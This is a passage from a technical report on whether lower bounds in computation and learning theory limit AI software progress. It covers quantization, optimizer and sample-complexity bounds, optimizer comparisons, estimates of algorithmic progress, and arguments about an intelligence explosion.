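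Weights that take up b bits in total can't store more than b bits of random facts. The proof is the same counting argument as for models with a fixed-size state. If the first section's example model stores 2 bits per parameter, any model that holds the same facts in its weights needs at least 34 billion bits, or 4.3 GB, whatever its design. In NVFP4 the example model takes up 9.7 GB, which leaves a headroom of about 2.25. If it stored 3.6 bits per parameter, the headroom would be only 1.25. A developer can avoid this limit by letting the model look facts up instead of storing them.

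### From 4 bits to 1 and below

If every weight must have its own whole number of bits, the lowest possible precision is 1 bit.

| Format | Bits per weight | Size of the example model | Maximum tokens per second | Headroom from NVFP4 to this format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 34.4 GB | 559 | – |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 9.7 GB | 1,990 | 1 |
| Ternary | 1.58 | 3.4 GB | 5,600 | 2.8 |
| Binary | 1 | 2.1 GB | 8,900 | 4.5 |

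*Decoding for one user on a Rubin GPU, calculated from the bandwidth formula without the KV cache or the scales that ternary and binary formats also need.*

The real gain is probably much smaller, because a model with 1-bit weights needs more parameters to perform as well. Kumar and colleagues' formula has one factor instead of three when only the weights have low precision. With γ still at 3.9, going from 4 bits to 1 while adding enough parameters to keep the same loss would shrink the total size by a factor of only 1.4. This estimate extrapolates below the 3 bits at which they trained, and better training methods could improve on it. On chips whose fastest circuits multiply 4-bit numbers, 1-bit weights would reduce memory traffic but not arithmetic.

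A developer can use less than 1 bit per weight on average by pruning the model, which means setting many weights to zero. If nine out of ten weights are zero and the rest are +1 or −1 at random, an ideal code needs 0.57 bits per weight, and most of that records which weights are not zero. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy's theorem similarly shows that, below 0.906 bits per entry, the best method for Gaussian matrices ignores some coordinates entirely. At half a bit per entry, it ignores about 45 per cent of them.

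Mixtures of experts also read fewer bits per token, and they lose little knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model of the same total size, although it used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time. The counting limit applies to everything the model stores, so it doesn't prevent such a model from reading far fewer bits per token. The bounds on rounding error don't limit how few parameters a model needs either.

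## Is there a proven minimum of training for a given ability?

The bounds so far mostly limit execution efficiency. To limit learning efficiency, a proof would have to show that every way of acquiring some ability takes at least a certain amount of training. Theorists have proved minimums for how many steps an optimizer needs and how many examples a learner needs, but only for problems they can define exactly.

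### How many gradients an optimizer needs

In the 1970s Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin found a way to measure the work of optimization without knowing how the optimizer operates. The optimizer looks for the lowest point of an unknown function by querying an "oracle," which returns the function's value and gradient at any point the optimizer chooses. They counted only these queries. In training, a point is one setting of the model's weights, the function is the loss, and a query is one forward and backward pass.

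Suppose the function is convex (bowl-shaped), its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and the search starts at distance R from the minimum. Plain gradient descent gets within LR²/(2T) of the lowest value after T queries. Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method adds momentum and gets within 2LR²/(T + 1)². To get within LR²/1,000,000 of the lowest value, gradient descent may need 500,000 queries, while Nesterov's method needs about 1,400.

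The proof that no gradient method can do much better uses functions that work like a chain. An example is ½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₂ − x₁)² + ½(x₃ − x₂)² and so on, which is lowest when every variable is 1. If the search starts with all variables at 0, the first gradient is zero in every direction except x₁. The gradient shows which way to move x₂ only after x₁ has moved. If the chain is more than twice as long as the number of queries, the optimizer is still far from the minimum when it stops. Hiding the chain at an unknown angle in a space with many more dimensions defeats methods that try to guess ahead. In the example, this argument shows that at least about 305 queries are necessary. Yoel Drori proved in 2017 that the exact minimum is just under 1,000, which a refinement of Nesterov's method achieves. Nesterov's own method therefore has a headroom of only about 1.4.

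The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and finding the lowest point of an arbitrary non-convex function can take exponentially many queries. Theorists therefore pursue the easier goal of finding any point where the gradient has length at most ε. With exact gradients, gradient descent does this in a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², and *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) proves that no method can improve on this rate unless the function is smoother than the usual assumptions require.

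Training also estimates each gradient from a sample of the data, which adds noise. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proves that any method then needs a number of gradient samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ in the worst case. The hard functions are again chains, with about 1/ε² links. Each sample usually gives zero for the next link, but with a small probability p it gives the true value divided by p, which keeps the average correct. The true value is about ε, so the variance is about ε²/p. If the variance has a fixed upper limit, p can be as small as about ε². Finding each link then takes about 1/ε² samples, so finding all of them takes about 1/ε⁴.

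Stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method, achieves this rate. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many samples. Under a stronger smoothness assumption the bound falls to 1/ε³, and Arjevani and colleagues showed that some newer methods achieve that bound.

### Why these worst cases say little about neural networks

A network can have a small gradient without having gained any ability. If a network has several layers and no constant terms, and all its weights are zero, then changing any one weight slightly has no effect on its output. Its gradient is therefore zero, so it meets the theorem's goal before any training.

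The worst-case guarantees also don't reflect what works in practice. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that, for a wide range of gradient methods, any useful guarantee for the final point of the search, or for a fixed average of the points along the way, must get worse as the number of parameters grows. Yet developers routinely deploy the final weights or an average of recent ones, and these usually work well.

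The loss functions used in real training probably don't contain long hidden chains, so an optimizer can improve on stochastic gradient descent in practice even though no method beats it in the worst case. Experiments are needed to find out how much improvement is still possible.

### Muon against well-tuned AdamW

AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, scales each parameter's step separately, by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes the update for each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon averages the recent gradients of a weight matrix and then makes the singular values of this average nearly equal, so that weak directions get about as large an update as strong ones.

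It does this using only matrix products, which apply the formula 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ to every singular value s five times. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71, and one of 0.9 ends at 0.68. SOAP, a related optimizer, rotates the gradient matrix so that its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, then applies an Adam-style update.

The inventors of several new optimizers had reported that they trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned 11 optimizers separately and found smaller gains. Much of the difference came from earlier comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW. In a widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast, a larger gain than any new optimizer gave over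 well-tuned AdamW. Matrix methods such as Muon were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A formula fitted to these runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disagree. They found a steady gain of about 1.4 between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the learning rate and weight decay were scaled correctly with model size. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. They also point out that such comparisons are sensitive, because loss falls so slowly with computation that a 2 per cent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent difference in estimated compute.

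Results at larger scale count against the predicted crossover at 7 billion parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, an NVIDIA study, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 to 72 billion parameters on trillions of tokens, and both matrix methods consistently outperformed AdamW. The matrix methods also kept their quality with up to 100 million tokens per step, whereas AdamW got worse. This could matter more than a gain of 1.1 or 1.4, because the number of tokens per step helps determine how many chips a training run can use before data movement leaves them idle.

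A training method that needs fewer tokens can still take longer. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026), Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW from the same text on two small language models, but AdamW had the lower loss after equal time. Muon's optimizer step took 56 to 63 per cent of the training time. This overhead shrinks in large runs. For an n-by-n weight matrix and b tokens per step, Muon's five rounds take about 5n/b times as much arithmetic as the rest of the training step. That ratio is nearly half for Akhtar and colleagues' larger model, with n = 384 and b = 4,096, but only 0.5 per cent for n = 4,096 and 4 million tokens per step.

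Most of these gains are constant factors. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, Everett and Qiu (2026) looked for an optimizer whose advantage grows with longer training. They trained models with up to 253 million parameters on up to 256 times the usual amount of text. Muon's saving in tokens stayed roughly constant as training got longer. ADANA, an optimizer that averages over more and more past steps as training continues, started behind Muon but overtook it in the longest runs. If that pattern held for large models, ADANA's saving could eventually exceed any fixed factor.

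| Comparison | Model size (parameters) | Matrix methods relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and colleagues | 18 and 34 million | better per token, worse per second |
| Everett and Qiu | 51–253 million | roughly constant saving in tokens |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million | up to 1.4 times as fast |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 1.1 times as fast |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million–1.4 billion | about 1.4 times as fast |
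| Khona and colleagues | up to 72 billion | consistently better |

*Language models only. Apart from the comparison per second, the studies measure training tokens or computation, not running time.*

### How many examples any learner needs

A minimax bound gives the error that even the best learner makes on the hardest problem in a class after seeing n examples. In a standard case, the learner sees n noisy values of an unknown function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and must predict its values elsewhere. The bound depends on d and the function's smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives it has.

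To see why, we can divide the space of inputs into h^(−d) cells with sides of length h, each containing about nh^d examples. The function may have a small bump up or down in each cell, and smoothness limits the bump's height to about h^β. Telling up from down despite the noise takes about 1/h^(2β) examples in that cell. With fewer, the learner can only guess, and its squared error is about h^(2β). Setting nh^d equal to 1/h^(2β) gives a minimum squared error that shrinks like n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method has a better rate and that some methods achieve this one.

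With β = 2 and ten inputs, the exponent is 4/14, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many examples. With 100 inputs, it takes about 67 million (2²⁶) times as many. Greater smoothness offsets most of the effect of the extra inputs, so with β = 10 and 100 inputs the factor is only 64.

Language models learn much faster than such a worst case suggests. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fits a scaling law in which the part of the loss due to limited data shrinks like D^(−0.28), where D is the number of training tokens. Halving that part takes about 12 times as much text. This is close to the rate for a function with β = 2 and ten inputs, although a language model's input contains thousands of tokens. Sharma and Kaplan suggested in 2020 that such exponents reflect a much smaller number of dimensions in which real data vary, but nobody has proved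 this for text.

A measured scaling law describes what one kind of model achieved with one kind of data and training. It gives an upper bound on the minimum training needed for a given ability, not a lower bound, because a better method could lower the whole curve or make it steeper.

### Choosing, generating and distilling data

Stone's bound assumes that examples arrive at random from a fixed source. A learner that can choose its examples may need far fewer. Suppose the task is to find the point between 0 and 1 where a label changes from "no" to "yes". Finding it to within a millionth takes about a million random examples, but a learner that always asks for the label at the midpoint of the remaining interval needs 20. A bound for random examples therefore doesn't carry over to chosen ones, though the saving may be much smaller for harder problems.

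Developers choose data by filtering web pages or picking problems that a model can almost solve. They can also generate examples, for instance by having a model attempt proofs and keeping those that a proof checker accepts. The new information then comes from computation and the rules of logic, not from more human text.

In distillation, a small model learns from the probabilities a larger model assigns to possible next words, instead of from single words. If the true probability of a particular next word is 60 per cent, estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,400 samples. The larger model provides its own estimate directly. The larger model must still be trained, but many smaller ones can then learn from it.

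### Which hardness results survived October 2026

Even with enough examples, learning may take too much computation. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025), the number of examples needed to learn a class of functions depends on its VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way). The simplest learner that succeeds with that many examples tries every function in the class.

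Juntas show how large the gap can be. A k-junta is a yes-or-no function that depends on only k of its N inputs. If N = 1,000 and k = 10, fewer than 8,000 examples are enough to reach 90 per cent accuracy with 90 per cent confidence. But the known method that works for every distribution of inputs checks the 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten inputs one by one. Even at one operation per set, checking them all would take a quarter of the arithmetic in the example model's training run.

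In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, Vardi (2026) proved that no method can do much better if learning with errors (LWE), a problem from cryptography, is as hard as many cryptographers assume. The LWE problem is to determine whether a long list of slightly wrong equations has a hidden common solution. For example, if the solution is (3, 5) and only remainders after division by 17 count, 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 should equal 7, but the list might give 8. The theorem covers learners that output any kind of model, including a transformer.

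When k is about log N, the known method takes N^(O(log N)) steps, and Vardi rules out reducing the exponent by much more than a factor of (log log N)². At N = 1,000, that factor is about 11. If the hidden constants were 1, the exponent could still fall from 10 to about 1, so the theorem excludes almost nothing at this size.

Another result concerns a single artificial neuron, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is at least 0. In *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the neuron generates bits one at a time, and each new bit becomes an input for the next. This lets it carry out any computation that takes a polynomial number of steps. If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, these computations include functions whose outputs no efficient program can distinguish from random ones. No efficient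 learner that sees only inputs and final answers can then learn every such neuron. This limit doesn't apply if the developer also includes the intermediate bits in the training data, because each bit is an example of a simple threshold rule, which a program can fit efficiently.

The refutations of ETH and SETH in October 2026 removed the basis of several other results.

| What is hard to learn | Assumption | After October 2026 |
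|---|---|---|
| Monotone formulas | randomised ETH | lost its basis |
| Decision trees and DNF formulas, if the learner must output a DNF formula | randomised ETH | lost its basis |
| Kernel methods and a network's last layer, in less than quadratic time | SETH | lost its basis |
| Juntas and decision trees, with any kind of output | LWE | not refuted |
| A single neuron, from final answers only | one-way functions | not refuted |

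*ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) appeared three months before the refutations. The second row is a theorem by Koch, Strassle and Tan, which Bshouty (2023) describes in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes*. A DNF formula is a list of conditions joined by "or". Both results assume that ETH also holds for randomised algorithms. The new algorithms refute this assumption too, because an algorithm that makes no random choices is a special case of a randomised one.

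Weaker versions may be recoverable. The older hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues use instead of ETH can't distinguish logarithmic factors in an exponent. This is a problem for the theorem on DNF formulas, because the exponent that the theorem rules out grows only like log log s, where s is the size of the formula. Xiaoyu Li has proposed a more finely graded family of hypotheses in a note on learning theory. Brunner and colleagues report that the new algorithms refute the strongest of them and leave the others open.

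*On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2017) covers kernel methods, which predict by comparing examples with one another. Proofs that derive quadratic bounds of this kind from SETH usually rely on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which is still open. A reviewer found the results unsurprising, because solving a kernel method exactly already requires comparing every pair of examples.

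The results in the table all show that certain functions are hard to learn in the worst case, but none shows that these functions include the abilities developers want from AI.

### What human learning shows

An existence argument gives an upper bound on the minimum, not a lower bound, because the minimum can be no higher than the compute used by a known learner. The first section's estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for human learning, which Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) also uses, corresponds to 30 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so the total could be anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

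The example model also takes about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the largest training runs had reached about 10²⁶ by late 2024. The difference in text is much larger. Children hear or read perhaps 100 million words by age 13, about a hundred-thousandth of the ten trillion tokens in the example. But the comparison lacks a common measure of ability, since a language model can also reproduce far more facts than any person.

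Critics object that the count starts at birth and so leaves out evolution. Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that evolution built much of what animals can do into the wiring of their brains, so learning within a lifetime only completes the process. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that repeating evolution's search would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP. One reply is that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections. It could still specify a good architecture and learning rule, which AI researchers are looking for. Whoever finds them can reuse them in every later model, so evolution's share of the computation counts toward research rather than toward each training run. But the human example doesn't show that this research would take little computation.

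Others object that comparing amounts of text leaves out bodily experience. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the eyes send about 2 megabytes per second to the brain. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, more than ten trillion tokens of text take up. Children also act on the world and see what happens, so they partly choose their own data. But much of what people see is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason.

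Forethought expects that AI could learn more efficiently than people, because people spend little of their time on focused study and because evolution searched blindly under biological constraints. These are reasons to expect a lower minimum of training, but they don't prove there is one, and Forethought calls its note rough.

### The nearest proven floor

Ordinary training does have one unconditional minimum, because a model can't learn more bits of arbitrary facts than its training text contains. At 2 bits per parameter, the example model holds 34 billion bits of facts. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, so the text must contain at least 2 billion tokens. This minimum leaves room to cut ten trillion tokens by a factor of about 5,000. A program that copies text to a disk needs to read each fact only once, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models were trained on each fact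 1,000 times.

The corresponding minimum for computation is far below what training now uses. Reading 2 billion tokens takes at least 2 billion operations, while training the example model takes about 10²⁴. Even the trillionfold reduction that Davidson and colleagues think possible would leave its training at 500 times this minimum. The minimum also applies only to storing facts. For an ability such as writing good code, nobody has proved a minimum close to the amount of computation that training now uses.

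## Where has software progress in AI come from?

Lower bounds can cap gains in execution efficiency but mostly can't cap gains in learning efficiency, so how much they could slow AI progress depends on which kind of gain that progress comes from. Most of the measured gains in training so far have come from learning efficiency.

### Measuring progress with scaling laws

Researchers usually measure software progress by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method matches an old one with a third of the FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Developers rarely retrain old designs at modern sizes, so researchers estimate the long-run rate from models that different teams published in different years.

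Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 scored on the same few text collections. They modelled the loss with a scaling law, A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They assumed that each year of better software has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and chose the factors that best fitted the data. Because training compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. For example, if better software doubled the effective number of parameters every 28 months and the effective amount of text every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

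Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is about a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. They extrapolated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold. They warn that their data do not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

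### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another study by Ho's team, puts models that took different tests on a single scale of ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly developers learn to match an existing model's ability. It draws a line through the models that reached each level with the least compute so far. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho compared these and other estimates, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and added a personal best guess.

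| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for the same ability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | – | 16 to 60 |

*The first row uses a later, wider interval that Ho calculated from updated data. The ranges measure different kinds of uncertainty.*

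A few unusual models can distort these estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. A reader of the catch-up post objected that its high figure depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

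The statistical models assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time, but developers with more compute may also have better methods. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of what Ho and colleagues estimated.

Distillation also inflates estimates of software progress, because they usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute.

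### What the ablations found

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablation experiments on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. To see how much each modern component contributed, they replaced the components one at a time with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
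|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | Normalization after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

*Normalization rescales the numbers that pass between layers, and position encodings mark the order of the tokens.*

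Multiplying these gains together overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the separate gains multiplied to 3.55, but the modern version's measured gain was 1.33 when they compared fitted curves and 2.7 when they compared individual training runs. They suggest that old components perform worse in a modern design than they did in their original designs.

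All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older kind of network to transformers, gave a combined gain of only 7.9 at this scale. Even with generous estimates from other studies for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), they could account for a gain of less than 100, far below 22,000.

### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing progress probably comes from methods that help large models more than small ones. Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The loss above a fixed minimum of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. By these exponents, each tenfold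 increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the compute the two need to reach the same loss.

Changing how developers divide compute between model size and training text also matters more at larger scale. Under a rule OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. Developers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained with it.

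For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rule and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else they included. These gains multiply to about 3,360, so the team compares them on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold one. On that scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the progress and the Chinchilla rule for 16 per cent.

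The total is very uncertain because the largest experiments used several orders of magnitude less compute than the 2023 models. Varying the gap between the two exponents by up to 25 per cent in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. There was also little earlier research to guide the choice of settings for the LSTM, so better settings might narrow the gap.

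Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the study by Gundlach and colleagues may still understate how much scale matters. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixtures of experts as a constant 2× gain, but two other studies found that the gain grew with compute. One found a 7× gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20× gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Why there is no single yearly rate

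If gains depend on scale, software can appear to improve without anyone inventing anything. Suppose developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with the same recipe every year but with steadily more compute. These models become about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

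The rate also depends on how much compute a developer has. A 3,360-fold gain spread evenly over 2012 to 2023 is a doubling of efficiency about every 11 months. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain was only about 20-fold, or a doubling about every 31 months. Using larger figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought estimated that from 2017 to 2025 efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew as it did historically, but about every 13 months when compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the progress at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers, which could happen only once.

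### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined publicly known model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained models on each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave only 3.7.

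The oldest collection contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest was far larger, and its makers had trained a classifier to select text likely to improve a model. Changing both data and recipe gave an average gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold product of the two separate gains.

Better data may help the largest models less. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large ones can learn from more of it. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but hurt when compute was high enough. Public data collections leave out the synthetic and expert-written data that leading companies now use.

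### What FLOP counts leave out

These studies measure training in FLOP, so they leave out most gains in execution. Many also estimate FLOP as 6 times parameters times tokens. That estimate would stay the same even if a program multiplied matrices with half as many operations.

FlashAttention speeds up training without reducing the arithmetic, so a study that measures only FLOP would not count its gains as algorithmic progress. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast with FlashAttention as with a popular implementation. The gain was 15 per cent over a record-holding BERT training program that experts had already tuned.

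Much of the gain from better kernels and communication shows up as higher utilization in a training run. In a 2022 report on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, Google gave a utilization of 46 per cent for its own run and 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. That is a 2.2-fold gain, and utilization can't exceed 100 per cent. It hasn't risen steadily either, since the 2026 runs described earlier were also at 21 per cent.

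Lower precision is the other large gain that FLOP counts miss. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers gained about a factor of 2, but only on chips with suitable circuits, so the gain is only partly due to software. The table includes only the move to 16 bits because developers rarely trained large models in 8 bits before 2024.

| Change | Approximate gain | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | Learning |
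| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | Learning |
| Other changes to the model | 2.6 | Learning |
| Utilization from 21 to 46 per cent | 2.2 | Execution |
| 32-bit to 16-bit numbers | 2 | Mostly execution |

*Training gains up to 2023. The first three rows are extrapolations by Gundlach and colleagues for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The last two are calculated from the figures in the text.*

The learning gains multiply to about 3,360 and the execution gains to about 4.4, so execution accounts for about 15 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. This comparison is rough because the utilization figures cover only two years and two companies. Even if utilization had started at 5 per cent, execution would account for about a quarter. For a developer with 10¹⁶ FLOP, whose learning gain was about 20, the same execution gains would make up a third of the total.

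Lower bounds on matrix products and data movement could have capped only the execution part. But the boundary isn't sharp. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, so it uses a GPU less efficiently in training than a transformer does. Patel and Han think the main contribution of many model changes was to make larger training runs possible, by preventing instability or memory shortages. FLOP savings don't measure that contribution.

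### Falling inference prices

Software progress also lowers the price users pay to run a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study by Gundlach's team, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models, on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. To separate software from other causes, the team looked only at open models, which many competing companies can offer, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining gain was about threefold a year.

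This figure combines both kinds of efficiency. A provider can charge less because a smaller model now reaches the same score, or because better software runs the same model more cheaply. The earlier figures on decoding suggest that execution gains alone could sustain the 3-fold rate for about two years. Going from 16-bit weights to NVFP4 makes decoding for one user at most 3.6 times as fast, and speculative decoding can multiply that speed by up to 3. Serving more users at once can lower the price further.

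Reasoning models complicate the trend because they write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first ones improved scores about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. But each answer takes more compute to generate, so part of the compute saved in training is used at inference instead.

### How often algorithms stop improving

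In most of computer science, an algorithm has to solve an exactly defined problem, and researchers can prove when no better one exists. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 such problems, from sorting to finding shortest paths. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with input size.

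Algorithms for about half of the problems improved little or not at all. For another 14 per cent, they improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, usually because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with a polynomial-time one. For the rest, the improvement depended heavily on the size of the input.

| Input size | Median improvement per year | Problems that improved faster than hardware |
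|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

*From Sherry and Thompson, who compared the algorithms with processor speeds from 1978 to 2017.*

Progress usually came in a few large steps. One example is the problem of finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps, and by 1982 researchers had reduced this to n², then n log n and finally n. Since any correct program has to read all n numbers, the growth rate couldn't fall any further.

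In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) looked up the best lower bounds for the same 113 problems. For 64 per cent of them, the best algorithm already matched the lower bound up to a constant factor, and for another 15 per cent the remaining gap grew more slowly than n. This may help explain why researchers improved the algorithms for about a third of the known problems in the 1970s but only 7 per cent in the 2010s.

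Some of these optimality results depend on conjectures. Liu counted the standard method for edit distance (the fewest single-letter changes that turn one text into another) as optimal because a faster one would refute SETH. The new SAT algorithms have since refuted SETH, but the bound would still follow from the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The gap between the best lower and upper bounds on the matrix multiplication exponent was still open in 2021, and the proof that the exponent is 9/4 has since closed it.

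Sherry and Thompson left out approximate methods, parallel programs and savings in memory, so neither FlashAttention nor quantization would count as an improvement in their survey. The switch from LSTMs to transformers wouldn't count either, because there is no exact problem that both networks solve.

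## Does complexity theory rule out an intelligence explosion?

Each lower bound in the earlier sections limits one part of the software, and none applies to the research that produces new AI methods. Some writers have argued that complexity theory also limits self-improvement as a whole, because improving software involves problems that are hard for any mind.

### The argument from hard problems

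Most versions of the argument depend on the difference between finding an answer and checking one. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every possible one.

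P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. Thousands of problems in NP, including SAT, are NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time.

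In online forum debates, supporters apply the argument directly to AI. An AI that redesigns itself has to lay out circuits, which involves versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities). It also has to manage memory, which involves graph colouring (labelling the points of a network so that linked points differ). Both problems are NP-complete. Supporters say that if P ≠ NP in a strong enough sense, improvements will soon become very hard to find. Some of them based this stronger assumption on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026.

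Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, argues more broadly in *"Intelligence" Is Not a Technical Term. Hardness Is* (2026) that hard problems are so common in nature that they will limit AI systems just as they limit people.

### Yampolskiy on the limits of computation

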